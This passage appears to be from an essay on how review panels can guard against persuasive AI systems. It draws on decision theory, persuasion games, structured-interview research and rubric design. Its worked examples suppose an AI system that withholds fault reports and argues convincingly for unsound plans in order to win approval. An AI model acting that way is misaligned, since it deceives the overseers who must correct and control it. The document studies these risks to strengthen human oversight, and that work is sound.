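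In an invented example, an overseer must accept or reject each of 100 proposals from an AI system, of which 70 are sound. She loses 3 points for accepting an unsound proposal and 1 for rejecting a sound one. If she doesn't read the AI's arguments, she should reject every proposal and lose 70 points, because accepting them all would lose her 90. If she reads the arguments, they convince her of 90 per cent of the sound proposals and 20 per cent of the unsound ones. If she then accepts only the proposals that convince her, she wrongly rejects 7 and wrongly accepts 6, so she loses 7 + 18 = 25 points, 45 fewer than without reading.

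But suppose the system argues so well that it also convinces her of 90 per cent of the unsound proposals. A convincing proposal then has the same chance of being sound as any other, 70 per cent. With these costs, she should accept a proposal only if that chance is above 75 per cent, because below that accepting has a higher expected cost than rejecting. If she understands this, she rejects everything, and the total cost is 70, the same as if she had read nothing. If she accepts whatever convinces her, she adds 7 for rejecting sound proposals to 81 for accepting unsound ones, and the total of 88 is worse than if she had not read the arguments.

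Good's theorem does not cover the overseer who pays 88, because it assumes that people choose the act with the highest expected value and update by conditionalization. This means that after an observation, their new probability for a hypothesis equals their earlier probability for it conditional on that observation. Ahmed and Salow point out that people must also know in advance that they will update this way, or they have no reason to expect a gain from looking. They cite John Geanakoplos's work showing that the theorem can fail for people who take signals at face value, forget things, think wishfully, cling to their beliefs or fail to imagine possibilities.

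The observation must also require no money, time or other resources, and making it must not affect anything that determines whether an act succeeds. Neither condition is certain to hold in a review of AI work. Reading a long plan takes hours, and if developers know that a panel accepts whatever reads well, they have less reason to make sure their systems' proposals are sound.

Ahmed and Salow think that even a perfect reasoner may sometimes do better not to look at evidence. In one example, an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and a glance narrows its position down to three neighbouring numbers. One bet pays a dollar if the number is odd, another pays a dollar if it is even, and each costs 60 cents. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the reasoner bets on even and loses. The same happens wherever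 the hand points. The example is controversial because it requires her to receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence she has received. If she knew that she had narrowed the position down to 52, 53 and 54, she could work out that the hand was at 53. Someone who finishes a long argument with a strong impression and no clear idea of what produced it may be in a similar position, but the case for binding later judgment doesn't depend on this example, because ordinary errors in updating are enough to support it.

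### Rules for listening to a persuader

An AI system that argues for its plan chooses what the overseer sees, and Good's theorem does not model that choice. Economists have studied this choice as a game between a speaker, who knows the facts and always wants approval, and a listener, who wants to approve only when the facts justify it.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, describe an employer who wants to hire an applicant if he did well enough on average in two previous jobs, but who has time to check only one. Each performance is a number from 0 to 1, all combinations are equally likely, and the applicant deserves the job if the two numbers add up to at least 1. An employer who picks the job to check, and hires if the score is at least ½, makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Letting the applicant pick the job does not help if the threshold stays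 at ½, because he will show the better one. Raising the threshold to ⅔ cuts the error rate to one in six, and no other rule does better.

The higher threshold still rejects deserving applicants whose scores are both respectable but below ⅔. It makes up for this by rejecting many applicants who have one good score and one bad one. A panel could apply the same principle in its rubric by requiring stronger results from a test the AI system chose to report than from one the panel chose.

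The listener in this model commits to a rule before the speaker says anything. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) asked whether he would still want to follow it afterwards. In one example, a television producer wants a guest with firm views. A candidate is a hawk with probability 0.2, a dove with probability 0.2, a pretender who can pass for either with probability 0.3, or ignorant with probability 0.3. Ignorant candidates can only stay silent. A producer who reasons naively hears a dovish statement, concludes that the speaker is more likely to be a pretender (0.3) than a real dove (0.2), and turns the candidate away. He does the same with hawkish statements and also rejects silent candidates, so he invites no one and is wrong 40 per cent of the time. If he commits to inviting anyone who states a view, he is wrong only about the pretenders, 30 per cent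 of the time.

The producer may not need to commit to his rule. If pretenders claim to be hawks half the time and doves the other half, a candidate who sounds dovish is a real dove with probability 0.2 / 0.35, or 4/7, so inviting him is sensible even without a commitment. Glazer and Rubinstein proved a general version of this for cases with finitely many possible situations and a listener who can only accept or reject. For any optimal rule, the speaker can act in a way that serves the speaker's own interests and also makes the rule worth following after the fact. But the speaker has to actually act that way. If every pretender claims to be a dove, the producer will want to break his rule for doves, whereas a producer who is bound to the rule is wrong 30 per cent of the time whatever the pretenders do.

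The result fails once the listener has three options. Glazer and Rubinstein give an abstract numerical example. It could describe a plan that has a hidden fault with probability 0.6. A panel can adopt the plan as written, adopt a modified version or shelve it. The modification repairs the plan if it is faulty but damages it if it is sound. Adopting the right version is worth 1 to the panel, adopting the wrong version −1, and shelving the plan 0. The AI system's payoff is highest if the panel adopts the plan as written and lowest if the panel shelves it. If the plan is faulty, the system can either disclose a test report that proves the fault or withhold the report.

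The panel's best rule is to adopt the modified version if it receives a fault report and to shelve the plan if it does not. The system then discloses every fault, because it prefers a modified plan to none, and the panel gets an average value of 0.6. But when no report arrives, the panel can infer that the plan is sound and will be tempted to adopt it. If the system expects this, it will hide its fault reports. The panel then does best to adopt the modified version every time, which is worth only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so even a perfectly rational panel gains from being unable to change its mind.

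### When commitment gains a rational listener nothing

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, worked out when a rational listener does not need commitment. In their main example, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth, and the professor wants as much as he can get. The professor has no evidence of his value with probability ½, and is then worth 60 on average. He has good news with probability ¼ and is worth 90, or bad news with probability ¼ and is worth 30. He can hide evidence but cannot fake it. A professor with good news shows it and gets 90. A professor with bad news hides it, so the dean pays everyone who shows no evidence their average value, 50.

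Commitment would not improve on this. To get professors to reveal bad news, the dean would have to promise more for bad news than for silence, and so pay the less valuable group more. Hart and colleagues prove that the outcome is the same with or without commitment when seven conditions hold, and that it can differ if any one of them is dropped. They do not discuss AI, so the failures in the last column are illustrations.

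| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail in a review of AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure is possible | The speaker can always reveal all its evidence | The full evidence is too long to present |
| Pretences chain together | If A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C | A system can stretch a score of 70 to 75, or 75 to 80, but not 70 to 80 |
| The speaker leans towards the truth | It reveals everything whenever that pays as well as any alternative | Training has rewarded approval and nothing else |
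| Surprising disclosures count as complete | The listener treats a disclosure that he did not expect anyone to make as the whole truth | The overseer assumes that the system is hiding something worse |
| The speaker's preferences are fixed | It prefers a higher reward whatever its evidence | The system wants only limited adoption of some plans |
| The listener has a single best reward | Whatever he believes about the evidence, his payoff rises up to one reward and falls beyond it | A compromise is worse than either extreme, as with the modified plan |
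| The listener's payoff is smooth | It is a differentiable function of the reward | A fixed penalty applies above a legal limit |

These conditions assume that the speaker may withhold evidence but not invent it. A false figure in an AI plan violates that assumption unless somebody catches it.

Most of the conditions concern the speaker, the evidence or what the listener wants, so they can hold even when the listener is tired. Fatigue mainly threatens the first condition, because a complete disclosure is of little use to someone who has stopped reading. The larger problem is that the model also assumes that the listener draws the right conclusions from what the speaker shows and leaves out, and a tired, persuadable person facing a skilled persuader may not do that.

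Suppose the dean forgets that silence can hide bad news and pays 60 to anyone who shows nothing. He pays the right amount to professors with no evidence but 30 too much to those with bad news, so his average squared error, which he wants to keep low, is ¼ × 30² = 225. If he pays 50, it is ½ × 10² + ¼ × 20² = 150. A rational dean works this out each time and needs no rule, but a forgetful one would gain a lot from a rule he had worked out earlier, when he remembered this. Hart and colleagues use their result to argue that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence. The equivalent rule in a rubric would be to give a below-average score to any test that the system could have reported but did not.

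These models therefore support binding for two reasons. Sometimes a rule changes what the speaker discloses, which benefits even an ideal listener. In other cases the rule only replaces bad later reasoning with better earlier reasoning, so its value depends on how bad the later reasoning would have been.

### Deciding now to ignore later arguments

Some philosophers would object that deciding in advance how far an argument may move you is dogmatic, even if it is useful. Saul Kripke showed how dogmatism can look rational, in a paradox that Gilbert Harman made widely known in 1973. If you know that something is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, because it points to something false. You should disregard evidence that you know is misleading, so you may disregard all future evidence against what you know. A panel that knew its criteria were correct could apparently use this reasoning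 to ignore every objection to them.

Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. If you know something today and then meet strong evidence against it, you may no longer know it, and you then have no grounds for calling the evidence misleading. This reply handles someone who has already met the evidence, but it is less effective against a person who decides today, while she still knows, never to look at or respond to such evidence. Kripke's version concerns that decision, and he blamed the conclusion on the demand that knowledge rule out every possibility of error. Borges (2015), in *On synchronic dogmatism*, argues that one can keep this demand and still block the conclusion.

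In *“Dogmatism” and Dogmatism*, Biro (2022) gives the most useful reply for a panel, which is that there is no real paradox. How we treat evidence depends on what we think we know, which may be false. A panel can think it knows what makes a good plan and be wrong, so confidence in its criteria does not entitle it to ignore an argument against them.

People have a better reason to bind themselves when they expect their later judgment to be impaired. According to the principle of reflection, which Bas van Fraassen named, people should defer to the opinions they expect to hold later, since their later selves will usually be better informed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* notes that people also foresee periods of impaired judgment, and for that reason limit how much money they take to a bar. Someone can do this because she expects to judge arguments for another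 drink badly, without believing that all of them are false. A panel can commit to criteria on the same grounds without thinking that the criteria are perfect.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a post on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander goes further and defends refusing to act on some arguments that one cannot refute. When he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world, it seemed obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He later read other cranks, who were just as convincing and contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not judge arguments in that field and deferred to professional archaeologists. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, he writes, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence, and one should keep one's prior belief. The same reasoning applies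 to the overseer who found 90 per cent of both sound and unsound proposals convincing.

Alexander is right about that case, but it is an extreme one. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a single AI adviser talked roughly half of the judges out of a correct answer and roughly three-quarters out of a wrong one. The arguments were dangerous, but they carried some information that a judge who ignored them all would have lost. This counts against Alexander's broader view that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for nearly everyone, nearly all the time. He mostly trusts his own reason, except with notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he concedes that only people who still take strange arguments seriously can discover that something basic is wrong.

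Under pre-commitment, a panel fixes its criteria and weights before it sees the AI system's argument. The argument can still change the panel's view of the facts, such as whether a pilot study was large enough, but it cannot change how much pilot studies matter.

### The break-even point

The invented example of 100 proposals can show when this restriction is worthwhile. Suppose that a panel using advance criteria accepts 80 per cent of the 70 sound proposals and 20 per cent of the 30 unsound ones. It wrongly rejects 14 and wrongly accepts 6. If each wrong acceptance counts as three wrong rejections, its weighted error is 14 + 18 = 32. A panel using open judgment accepts 90 per cent of the sound proposals, because it can recognize merits that the criteria left out, so it wrongly rejects only 7. If it accepts a share x of the unsound proposals, its weighted error is 7 + 90x.

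Both approaches have the same total loss when x = 25/90, or about 28 per cent, and open judgment does better only below that point. The margin is narrow because rejecting fewer sound proposals lowers open judgment's loss by 7, while each extra unsound proposal it accepts adds 3. Accepting just over two more unsound proposals than the 6 that the criteria allow would cancel the gain.

The break-even point moves when the assumptions change:

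| Assumption | Cost with advance criteria | Open judgment does worse above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 32 | 28% of unsound proposals accepted |
| A wrong acceptance costs 6 | 50 | 24% |
| Both mistakes cost 1 | 20 | 43% |
| 90 of the 100 proposals are sound | 24 | 50% |
| With advance criteria, the panel accepts only 60% of sound proposals | 46 | 43% |

An overseer will rarely know her own value of x, because an unsound proposal that she accepts seems sound to her, and the restaurant experiment suggests that she cannot use her confidence to tell the difference. Rahman and colleagues' judges were answering factual questions, so their error rates do not carry over directly to decisions about plans. Still, a single adviser led them to give up half of their correct verdicts, which makes a value of x above 28 per cent plausible.

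### Cases that favour binding

High stakes favour binding when the serious mistake would be to accept a bad proposal. Doubling the harm from a wrong acceptance lowers the break-even point from 28 to 24 per cent. As the harm increases further, the break-even point falls towards 20 per cent, which is the share of unsound proposals that the panel accepts with its criteria. But if rejecting a good plan would leave patients untreated, the same calculation makes the case for open judgment stronger.

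Claims that are hard to check raise x, because the overseer can judge little except how well the system argues. Criteria help here only if they require something she can verify. For example, a rubric could require a result from an outside laboratory, which she can confirm by telephone. A rubric that rewards "strong evidence" would still leave her judging claims she can't check.

Binding also makes more sense when the same kind of decision recurs. The panel can spread the work of writing criteria over many cases and roughly estimate x by comparing its past decisions with what happened later. This estimate will be better for acceptances than for rejections, because the faults of a bad plan usually show once it goes ahead, while nobody finds out how a rejected plan would have done. A panel that decides often also has a reputation to protect, which Glazer and Rubinstein mention as one reason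 a listener might keep to a rule.

Finally, people must already understand what makes a proposal good before they can set useful criteria. If the panel's criteria let through only 60 per cent of sound proposals instead of 80, open judgment is the better choice as long as it accepts fewer than 43 per cent of the unsound ones. This risk deserves attention because the rules that people wrote for themselves in the honour-society contest did not make them more accurate. A panel may have years of results to draw on when it sets criteria for routine purchases or repeated safety tests. If a plan is of a new kind, cheap to try and easy to undo, the panel would usually do better to read the argument first and keep its judgment open.

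## Writing the criteria before seeing the output

Employers have long faced a problem similar to the overseer's, because job applicants also argue for themselves and choose what to mention. Psychologists have studied one remedy, the structured interview, for decades, and a panel writing criteria for an AI system's work can use most of its steps.

An employer preparing a structured interview starts with a job analysis, a study of what people in the job do and what separates good work from bad. The employer then writes questions about that work, such as how the applicant once dealt with an angry client, and asks every applicant the same ones. Interviewers rate the answers on an anchored scale, which describes the kind of answer that earns each score, and often combine the ratings with a formula. In an unstructured interview, interviewers ask whatever comes to mind and form an overall impression.

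A panel reviewing AI work can follow much the same order. It works out what the decision is for, turns each aim into something a reader can observe, and describes what earns each score. It also states what evidence counts and practises on outputs that are not up for decision.

### How much structure helps in hiring

The usual measure of an interview's worth is its validity coefficient, the correlation between interview scores and job performance. A coefficient of 0 means the scores don't predict performance, and a coefficient of 1 means they predict it perfectly. With a coefficient of 0.42, people who score one standard deviation above average in the interview perform, on average, 0.42 standard deviations above average in the job.

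*The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) pooled 245 of these coefficients from 86,311 people and found that validity depended on what interviewers asked and how they ran the interview. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a widely cited summary in 1998. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) later concluded that most selection methods predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. The follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), sets the old and new estimates side by side. The last column below translates the new averages into a more familiar form, assuming that interview scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

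| Type of interview | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Middle 80% of settings | Chance that someone above average at interview is above average in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 | 64% |
| Unstructured | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 | 56% |

A coin toss would give 50 per cent, so even a structured interview is a modest guide. It still has the highest average validity of the methods Sackett and colleagues compared, ahead of job knowledge tests and intelligence tests.

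The estimates fell mainly because of a dispute about range restriction. If an employer hires only people who interviewed well, its staff's interview scores cover a narrow range, and the correlation is weaker among staff than it would be among all applicants. Researchers raise the figure to adjust for this. About 80 per cent of the studies had tested people already in their jobs, and Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviewers adjusted the figures from these studies far too much. Oh, Le and Roth replied that range restriction can matter in such studies too. Sackett and colleagues accept this for cases where an employer originally hired at most one applicant in ten by a method very similar to the one under test, but they think such cases were too rare to affect the averages.

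A panel that checks its own rubric will have the same problem. It will see results almost only for plans that scored well, so its scores will seem to predict success less accurately than they do.

Structured interviews vary widely in the table, and one at the low end of the range, at 0.18, is about as useful as an average unstructured interview. Huffcutt and Murphy, in *Structured interviews*, suggest some reasons. Employers can choose from as many as 18 structuring elements and use about six on average, but the mix varies. Some rate each answer against described examples, while others use a generic scale or give ratings only after the interview is over. The published averages therefore combine different practices and can't show how much of the benefit comes from fixing the criteria in advance.

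### Starting from the decision

Most of the top methods in Sackett and colleagues' ranking are ones that employers design for a particular job. Measures of general traits, such as conscientiousness, tend to do worse. By analogy, a panel should be wary of a stock checklist for "good AI output" and start from the decision it has to make. It can ask what the plan has to achieve, who would be harmed if the plan failed, and what the panel would regret not having checked a year from now. A criterion that answers none of these questions probably doesn't belong in the rubric. Adopting the interview format does not determine what to measure, since, as *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023) stresses, a method is distinct from what it measures.

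Evaluators can derive criteria from a good answer that already exists. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They had a language model extract from each of many published research papers a research goal and a list of features that any good plan for reaching that goal should have. Machine learning experts then rated the items for 100 goals from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that no good plan could omit the feature, a 4 that a good plan would probably need it, and a 3 that it was a design choice that a good plan might replace with something else. The experts gave 84 per cent of the items at least a 4.

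That is a good result for an automatic method, but it leaves about one item in six that a good plan could fail. A panel that models its criteria on the plan already in use runs the same risk, because an AI system may have found a different way to reach the same end. The panel can use the experts' five-point scale to test its criteria. It should remove any item that scores 3 or less, or rewrite it as the aim that the design choice serves.

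The rule that every applicant answers the same questions also applies here, and it is easy to neglect. The AI plan comes with a written argument for it, while the plan in use may have no advocate. If the panel has both plans described on the same form, with the same headings and word limit, it can compare them on equal terms.

### From an aim to something observable

Two people can read the same page and disagree about whether a plan has "quality of evidence". The panel can break that aim into questions it can find answers to. Has anyone tried the plan at a comparable site, and for how many months? Who collected the figures, and did they gain anything from a good result?

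*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) used items of this sort to grade AI answers to business school cases. In its example case, a manufacturer is considering whether to enter the European market. Two of the items, which a grader can check by reading the answer, are whether it gets the size of that market right and whether it clearly recommends entering or waiting.

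Even questions that look factual need careful wording. Huffcutt and Murphy point out that an applicant who is asked about an angry client could describe either his typical or his best performance, and that the two are only weakly related. "Has this plan worked elsewhere?" has the same flaw, since a system arguing for the plan can answer with the most successful site. "What was the average result across every site that tried it?" leaves the system less room to select favorable results.

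### Describing what earns each score

Once a criterion is observable, the panel has to describe what each score means. David Quinn's experiment, recounted in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, suggests how much these descriptions can matter. He asked 1,549 American teachers to grade a short piece of writing, supposedly by a boy in second grade, about his weekend. The text and handwriting were the same for every teacher, except that the boy's brother was called Dashawn in one version, to signal that the author was Black, and Connor in the other, to signal that he was white.

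The teachers first rated the piece on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no explanation of what grade-level writing looks like. They then rated it on a four-point rubric that covered only how well the boy recounted an event, from failing to recount one to recounting it with well-elaborated detail.

| Scale | Share giving a passing rating, white author | Share giving a passing rating, Black author |
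|---|---|---|
| Grade level, undefined | About 35% | About 30% |
| Specific rubric | About 37% | About 37% |

The gap was 4.7 percentage points on the vague scale and nearly zero on the rubric. Quinn found no link between the bias in teachers' grades and their racial attitudes, as measured by a reaction-time test and a questionnaire. If that holds more widely, an organization could not solve the problem by choosing graders based on their racial attitudes.

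The two scales differed in more than their wording, though. One had seven points and the other four, and Quinn says he cannot rule out that this explains part of the result. Every teacher also used the vague scale first, but that order probably doesn't explain the result, because a biased first rating would more likely have carried over into the second than cancelled itself out. A bigger complication is that the rubric was narrower. Teachers using the grade-level scale could consider spelling, grammar and creativity, and bias may have entered through any of these. A panel that narrows a criterion likewise leaves fewer places for bias to enter, but it also stops counting whatever it has left out.

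For the running example, the panel might rewrite its reversibility criterion like this. The figures are invented.

| | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the plan reversible? | If the organization dropped the plan after six months, how long would it take to get a replacement running, and what would the switch cost? |
| Score of 10 | Fully reversible | At most a week, and under 1% of the annual budget |
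| Score of 8 | Mostly reversible | At most a month, and under 5% |
| Score of 6 | Fairly reversible | At most three months, and under 10% |
| Score of 4 | Not very reversible | At most a year, and under 20% |
| Score of 2 | Barely reversible | Slower or more expensive than that |
| Score of 0 | Irreversible | Something essential is lost for good, such as patient records |
| If time and cost point to different scores | Not stated | The lower score applies |
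| Evidence that counts | Not stated | Contract terms or a completed trial of the switch; a plan with neither scores at most 3 |

Odd scores are for cases that fall in between. Suppose the AI system writes that its phased rollout and regular review points make the plan fully reversible. A reader who likes the plan could reasonably give it a 9 under the vague version, but under the usable version they still have to find a number of weeks, a sum of money and a document that supports both figures.

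Without the evidence line, the AI system's own estimate of three weeks would earn an 8. With it, a plan that has no contract terms and no trial would fail outright if the panel adopts the floor of 4 it considered for reversibility. The panel should decide while drafting whether it wants that result.

### Signs of a bad criterion

Having two graders score the same output is an easy way for the panel to find out whether they read a criterion differently. Researchers often report the result as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two graders agree on 85 per cent of items and chance would give 40 per cent, kappa is (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.75. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

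*Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (Tseng, Akgun and Liu, 2026) measured how clearer wording in a rubric affects agreement between scorers. The rubric was for pretest questions, which students attempt before they have been taught the material. Two experienced instructors who each scored 60 questions reached a kappa of 0.73 with the first version and 0.78 with a more explicit one. The gain is small, and the instructors scored a different set of questions each time because the two versions also guided how the questions were written.

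An AI grader, GPT-5.1, benefited much more. When it rated how open-ended a question was, its agreement with the human ratings rose from 55.7 to 83.3 per cent. When it kept the old rubric but was told to reason through each score first, agreement rose only to 63.0 per cent.

Before the revision, the AI grader had taken words such as "explain" and "why" as signs that a question called for analysis, even when students only had to show that they understood a concept. Tseng and colleagues responded by separating each quality from the surface features that resemble it and listing what counts as evidence for each level. They also added a rule for choosing a level and defined the boundary between neighbouring levels. A panel could similarly specify in its rubric that the word "pilot" in a plan is not evidence that anyone ran a pilot.

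A shared rubric doesn't guarantee agreement on harder material. Goel and colleagues had three experts compare each pair of AI-written research plans, using five common criteria and a ten-point scale with descriptions of most scores. One plan came from an ordinary model and the other from a version trained on the extracted rubrics. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70 per cent of their judgments, but all three agreed on only 33 of the 100 goals. If each expert had independently picked at random, with a 70 per cent chance of choosing the trained model's plan, all three would have been expected to agree on 37 per cent of the goals (0.7³ + 0.3³). Tied scores may explain some of the disagreement, but the experts seem to have shared a general preference for the trained model's plans much more than a view of which plan was better in a given case.

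The experts also applied the specific rubrics more loosely than their instructions allowed. They were supposed to mark an item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan passed seven tests, including whether it was specific, justified and free of overlooked flaws, but they tended to accept a plan that addressed the item at all. When most of the experts had marked an item as satisfied, individual AI graders agreed only 22 to 49 per cent of the time. Like the complicated rule in the honour-society contest, seven tests for a single yes-or-no mark are probably too much for a person to apply every time.

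The AI graders agreed most on the most concrete criterion, whether the plan did what the item required (kappa 0.57 to 0.63). They agreed less on whether the plan had a well-justified rationale or overlooked flaws (kappa about 0.20 to 0.35). A panel should expect to disagree most on criteria with similarly less concrete wording.

Some criteria reward confidence. Huffcutt and Murphy warn that skilled talkers can impress interviewers even when the interviewers use carefully anchored scales. In their example, an accountant who excels at tax but seems distant in the interview loses the job to a livelier, less capable rival. Speaking well deserves credit in a sales job because it is part of the work. An AI system's fluency is almost never part of what makes its plan good, but a criterion such as "makes a convincing case" still rewards it.

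Length is a related problem, especially for checklists. If a grader awards a point for each item that a plan covers and deducts nothing for mistakes, an extra paragraph can raise the score but never lower it. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that such grading generally ignores false or unsupported statements about anything outside the checklist. Goel and colleagues saw plans grow much longer when they trained a model to satisfy rubrics, so they penalized plans over 750 words. The penalty controlled length but didn't keep the plans simple. Experts judged the trained model's plan more feasible than the plan it was compared with only 36.4 per cent of the time.

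A panel can check whether a criterion rewards style by having someone rewrite an old output twice, once in a more confident tone and once at double the length, without adding facts. If people who have not seen the original score either rewrite higher than others score the original, the criterion is rewarding style.

### What raters see, and when

The business benchmark and the study of research plans both controlled the order in which people saw things, but for different reasons.

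Patel and colleagues wanted to know whether an automatically written rubric and an AI grader could stand in for human graders. They recruited three people with experience of grading business cases and led them through seven steps on a website:

1. Judge whether the question and the instructor's model solution are usable.
2. Write a rubric of at least three items, without having seen the AI answer.
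3. Read the AI answer and mark which items it meets.
4. See the automated rubric for the first time and judge whether it is acceptable.
5. See the AI grader's score and reasoning, and judge those.
6. Compare the two rubrics.
7. Compare the two scores.

Goel and colleagues used nearly the reverse order. Their experts had the five general criteria and the ten-point scale to work with. After reading two plans, they stated a preference on each criterion and gave each plan an overall score. They read the ten specific rubric items only after that, then rated the importance of each item and checked the plans against them. The experts were instructed not to change their earlier ratings.

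| | Business benchmark | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment that the order protects | The grader's own criteria | The expert's overall preference |
| What it is protected from | The AI answer and the automated rubric | The specific rubric items |
| Judgment made after exposure | Whether the automated rubric is acceptable | Whether the rubric items matter |

Each order suits its purpose. Goel and colleagues had trained a model to satisfy rubrics, and they needed to know whether experts would prefer its plans for their own reasons. If the experts had read the rubric first, they might have just repeated it. But they rated the importance of each rubric item after reading two plans, so they may have considered some items necessary because a plan they liked included them.

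An overseer making a decision needs to follow the order of the business benchmark and write the criteria before seeing the output. Results from the benchmark's later steps show why. The AI grader's score was within ten percentage points of the human grader's own score only 40 per cent of the time, yet human graders who saw the AI's score and reasoning called the score acceptable or mainly acceptable 96 per cent of the time. Perhaps they recognized that several scores were defensible, or perhaps they were persuaded by the reasoning. Either way, people will usually accept a ready-made standard, so asking overseers to approve one is a poor substitute for having them write their own.

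When people write criteria separately, their scores can differ widely. The three graders had the same case and the same model solution, but their rubrics, which averaged 10.7 items, differed in length by 3.6 items on average. Only 14 of the 30 pairs of human scores were within ten points of each other. One AI answer received scores ranging from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on whose rubric was used. Ten answers are too few for a precise estimate, but a panel whose members each used their own rubric would clearly have trouble scoring consistently. Members can draft separately, so that the first person to speak doesn't determine the criteria, and then agree on one version before anybody opens the AI plan.

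How the criteria are enforced also matters. Quinn put his rubric on a separate screen and gave teachers no way to return to the first screen, which is safer than asking people not to revise. Goel and colleagues also had to make sure that the experts did the judging themselves. After a rater in a pilot was caught using a language model, they hid instructions in white text, invisible to a person but readable by a model given the pasted document. A panel that writes its own criteria but lets an AI assistant do the scoring loses much of the protection that writing them first was meant to provide.

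### Practising on other outputs

Patel and colleagues had each grader complete a practice assignment covering all seven steps before scoring anything that counted. Quinn gave his teachers no training, and his task was simple enough not to need it. But earlier research mentioned in Education Next suggests that rubrics make grading more consistent only if teachers learn how to use them.

A panel can practise on past plans, including some written by AI systems, as long as none is up for decision. Plans whose results the panel already knows are best, and at least one should have read well and failed. Members score each plan separately and then compare scores. Suppose one member gives an old plan 8 for reversibility and another gives it 4, because only the second counted the time needed to retrain staff. Reversibility has a 40 per cent weight, so this difference would move the total by 1.6 points,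 more than three times the required lead. Adding a line about retraining to the criterion would fix the problem. Even a one-point difference on reversibility moves the total by 0.4, so the panel should keep revising the criterion until larger gaps are rare.

At this stage it helps to follow the order Goel and colleagues used, in which each member writes down which of two old plans they prefer, and why, before applying the draft rubric. If the rubric favours the other plan, the panel has to work out whether the member was responding to good writing or to a real merit that the rubric leaves out. Because the plans are old, the panel can often check its answer against what happened.

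Practice also lets criteria drift happen harmlessly, before the criteria have to be final. The panel can stop editing the rubric when new practice plans no longer prompt changes, although a later plan may still raise a problem that the few practice plans didn't.

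## Setting the weights and the decision rule

After scoring a plan on each criterion in the rubric, the panel still has to turn the scores into a decision. It can use a formula fixed in advance, such as a weighted sum, or its members can form an overall impression from the scores and everything else they have read. Psychologists call the first method "mechanical" or "statistical" prediction and the second "clinical" or "holistic" prediction, and they have compared the two for more than seventy years. The choice matters more when an AI system argues for its own plan, because the argument can influence an overall impression at any point but can change a formula's result only through the scores.

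### Formulas against impressions

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early comparisons of formulas with expert judgment in a 1954 book. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* gives long extracts from it. Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly relevance is judged, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the expert or better. In one study, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 Minnesota students from two numbers, their school rank and an aptitude score. Counsellors had the same two numbers, several other tests, an eight-page form and an interview. The clerk's predictions correlated 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors' predictions.

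Meehl cautioned that nobody knew how skilled the experts were, and that nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis. Later evidence is broader and supports the same conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found experts substantially more accurate in only 6 to 16 per cent of studies, though they often did as well as the formula. Experts did worse relative to the formula when they had interview material.

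*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from hiring and university admissions. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

| Outcome | Formula | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
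| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and they often had more information than the formula used. But the evidence is uneven, because the expert figure in the last row comes from only 161 students, and the gap disappears for two of the five outcomes under a stricter correction for formulas that researchers had fitted to their own data.

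Kuncel and colleagues attribute much of the difference to inconsistency. A judge may weigh past achievements heavily for one candidate and lightly for the next. On average, such adjustments make predictions worse, though some could reflect insight. A formula built from a judge's own past decisions usually predicts more accurately than the judge does. A persuasive argument for a plan gives the panel a reason to make the same kind of adjustment.

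Experts are much better at scoring individual criteria than at combining the scores. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated how severe each case was. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the coded features did. A panel can divide the work in the same way by scoring each criterion and using a spreadsheet to add up the scores.

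### When more information makes judgment worse

An overall impression can also reflect information that no criterion covers. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, tested how such information affects predictions that people could otherwise have made well. They had 76 students each interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and predict that student's grade average for one term. They also gave the interviewers the student's earlier average and told them it was the best statistical predictor available. Most interviewers then made a second prediction, about a student they had not met.

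Predictions made after an interview correlated 0.31 with the actual grades, compared with 0.61 for predictions made without one. In the interview cases, the earlier grade average alone would have correlated 0.65. The interviewers had that average in front of them but strayed from it after the interviews.

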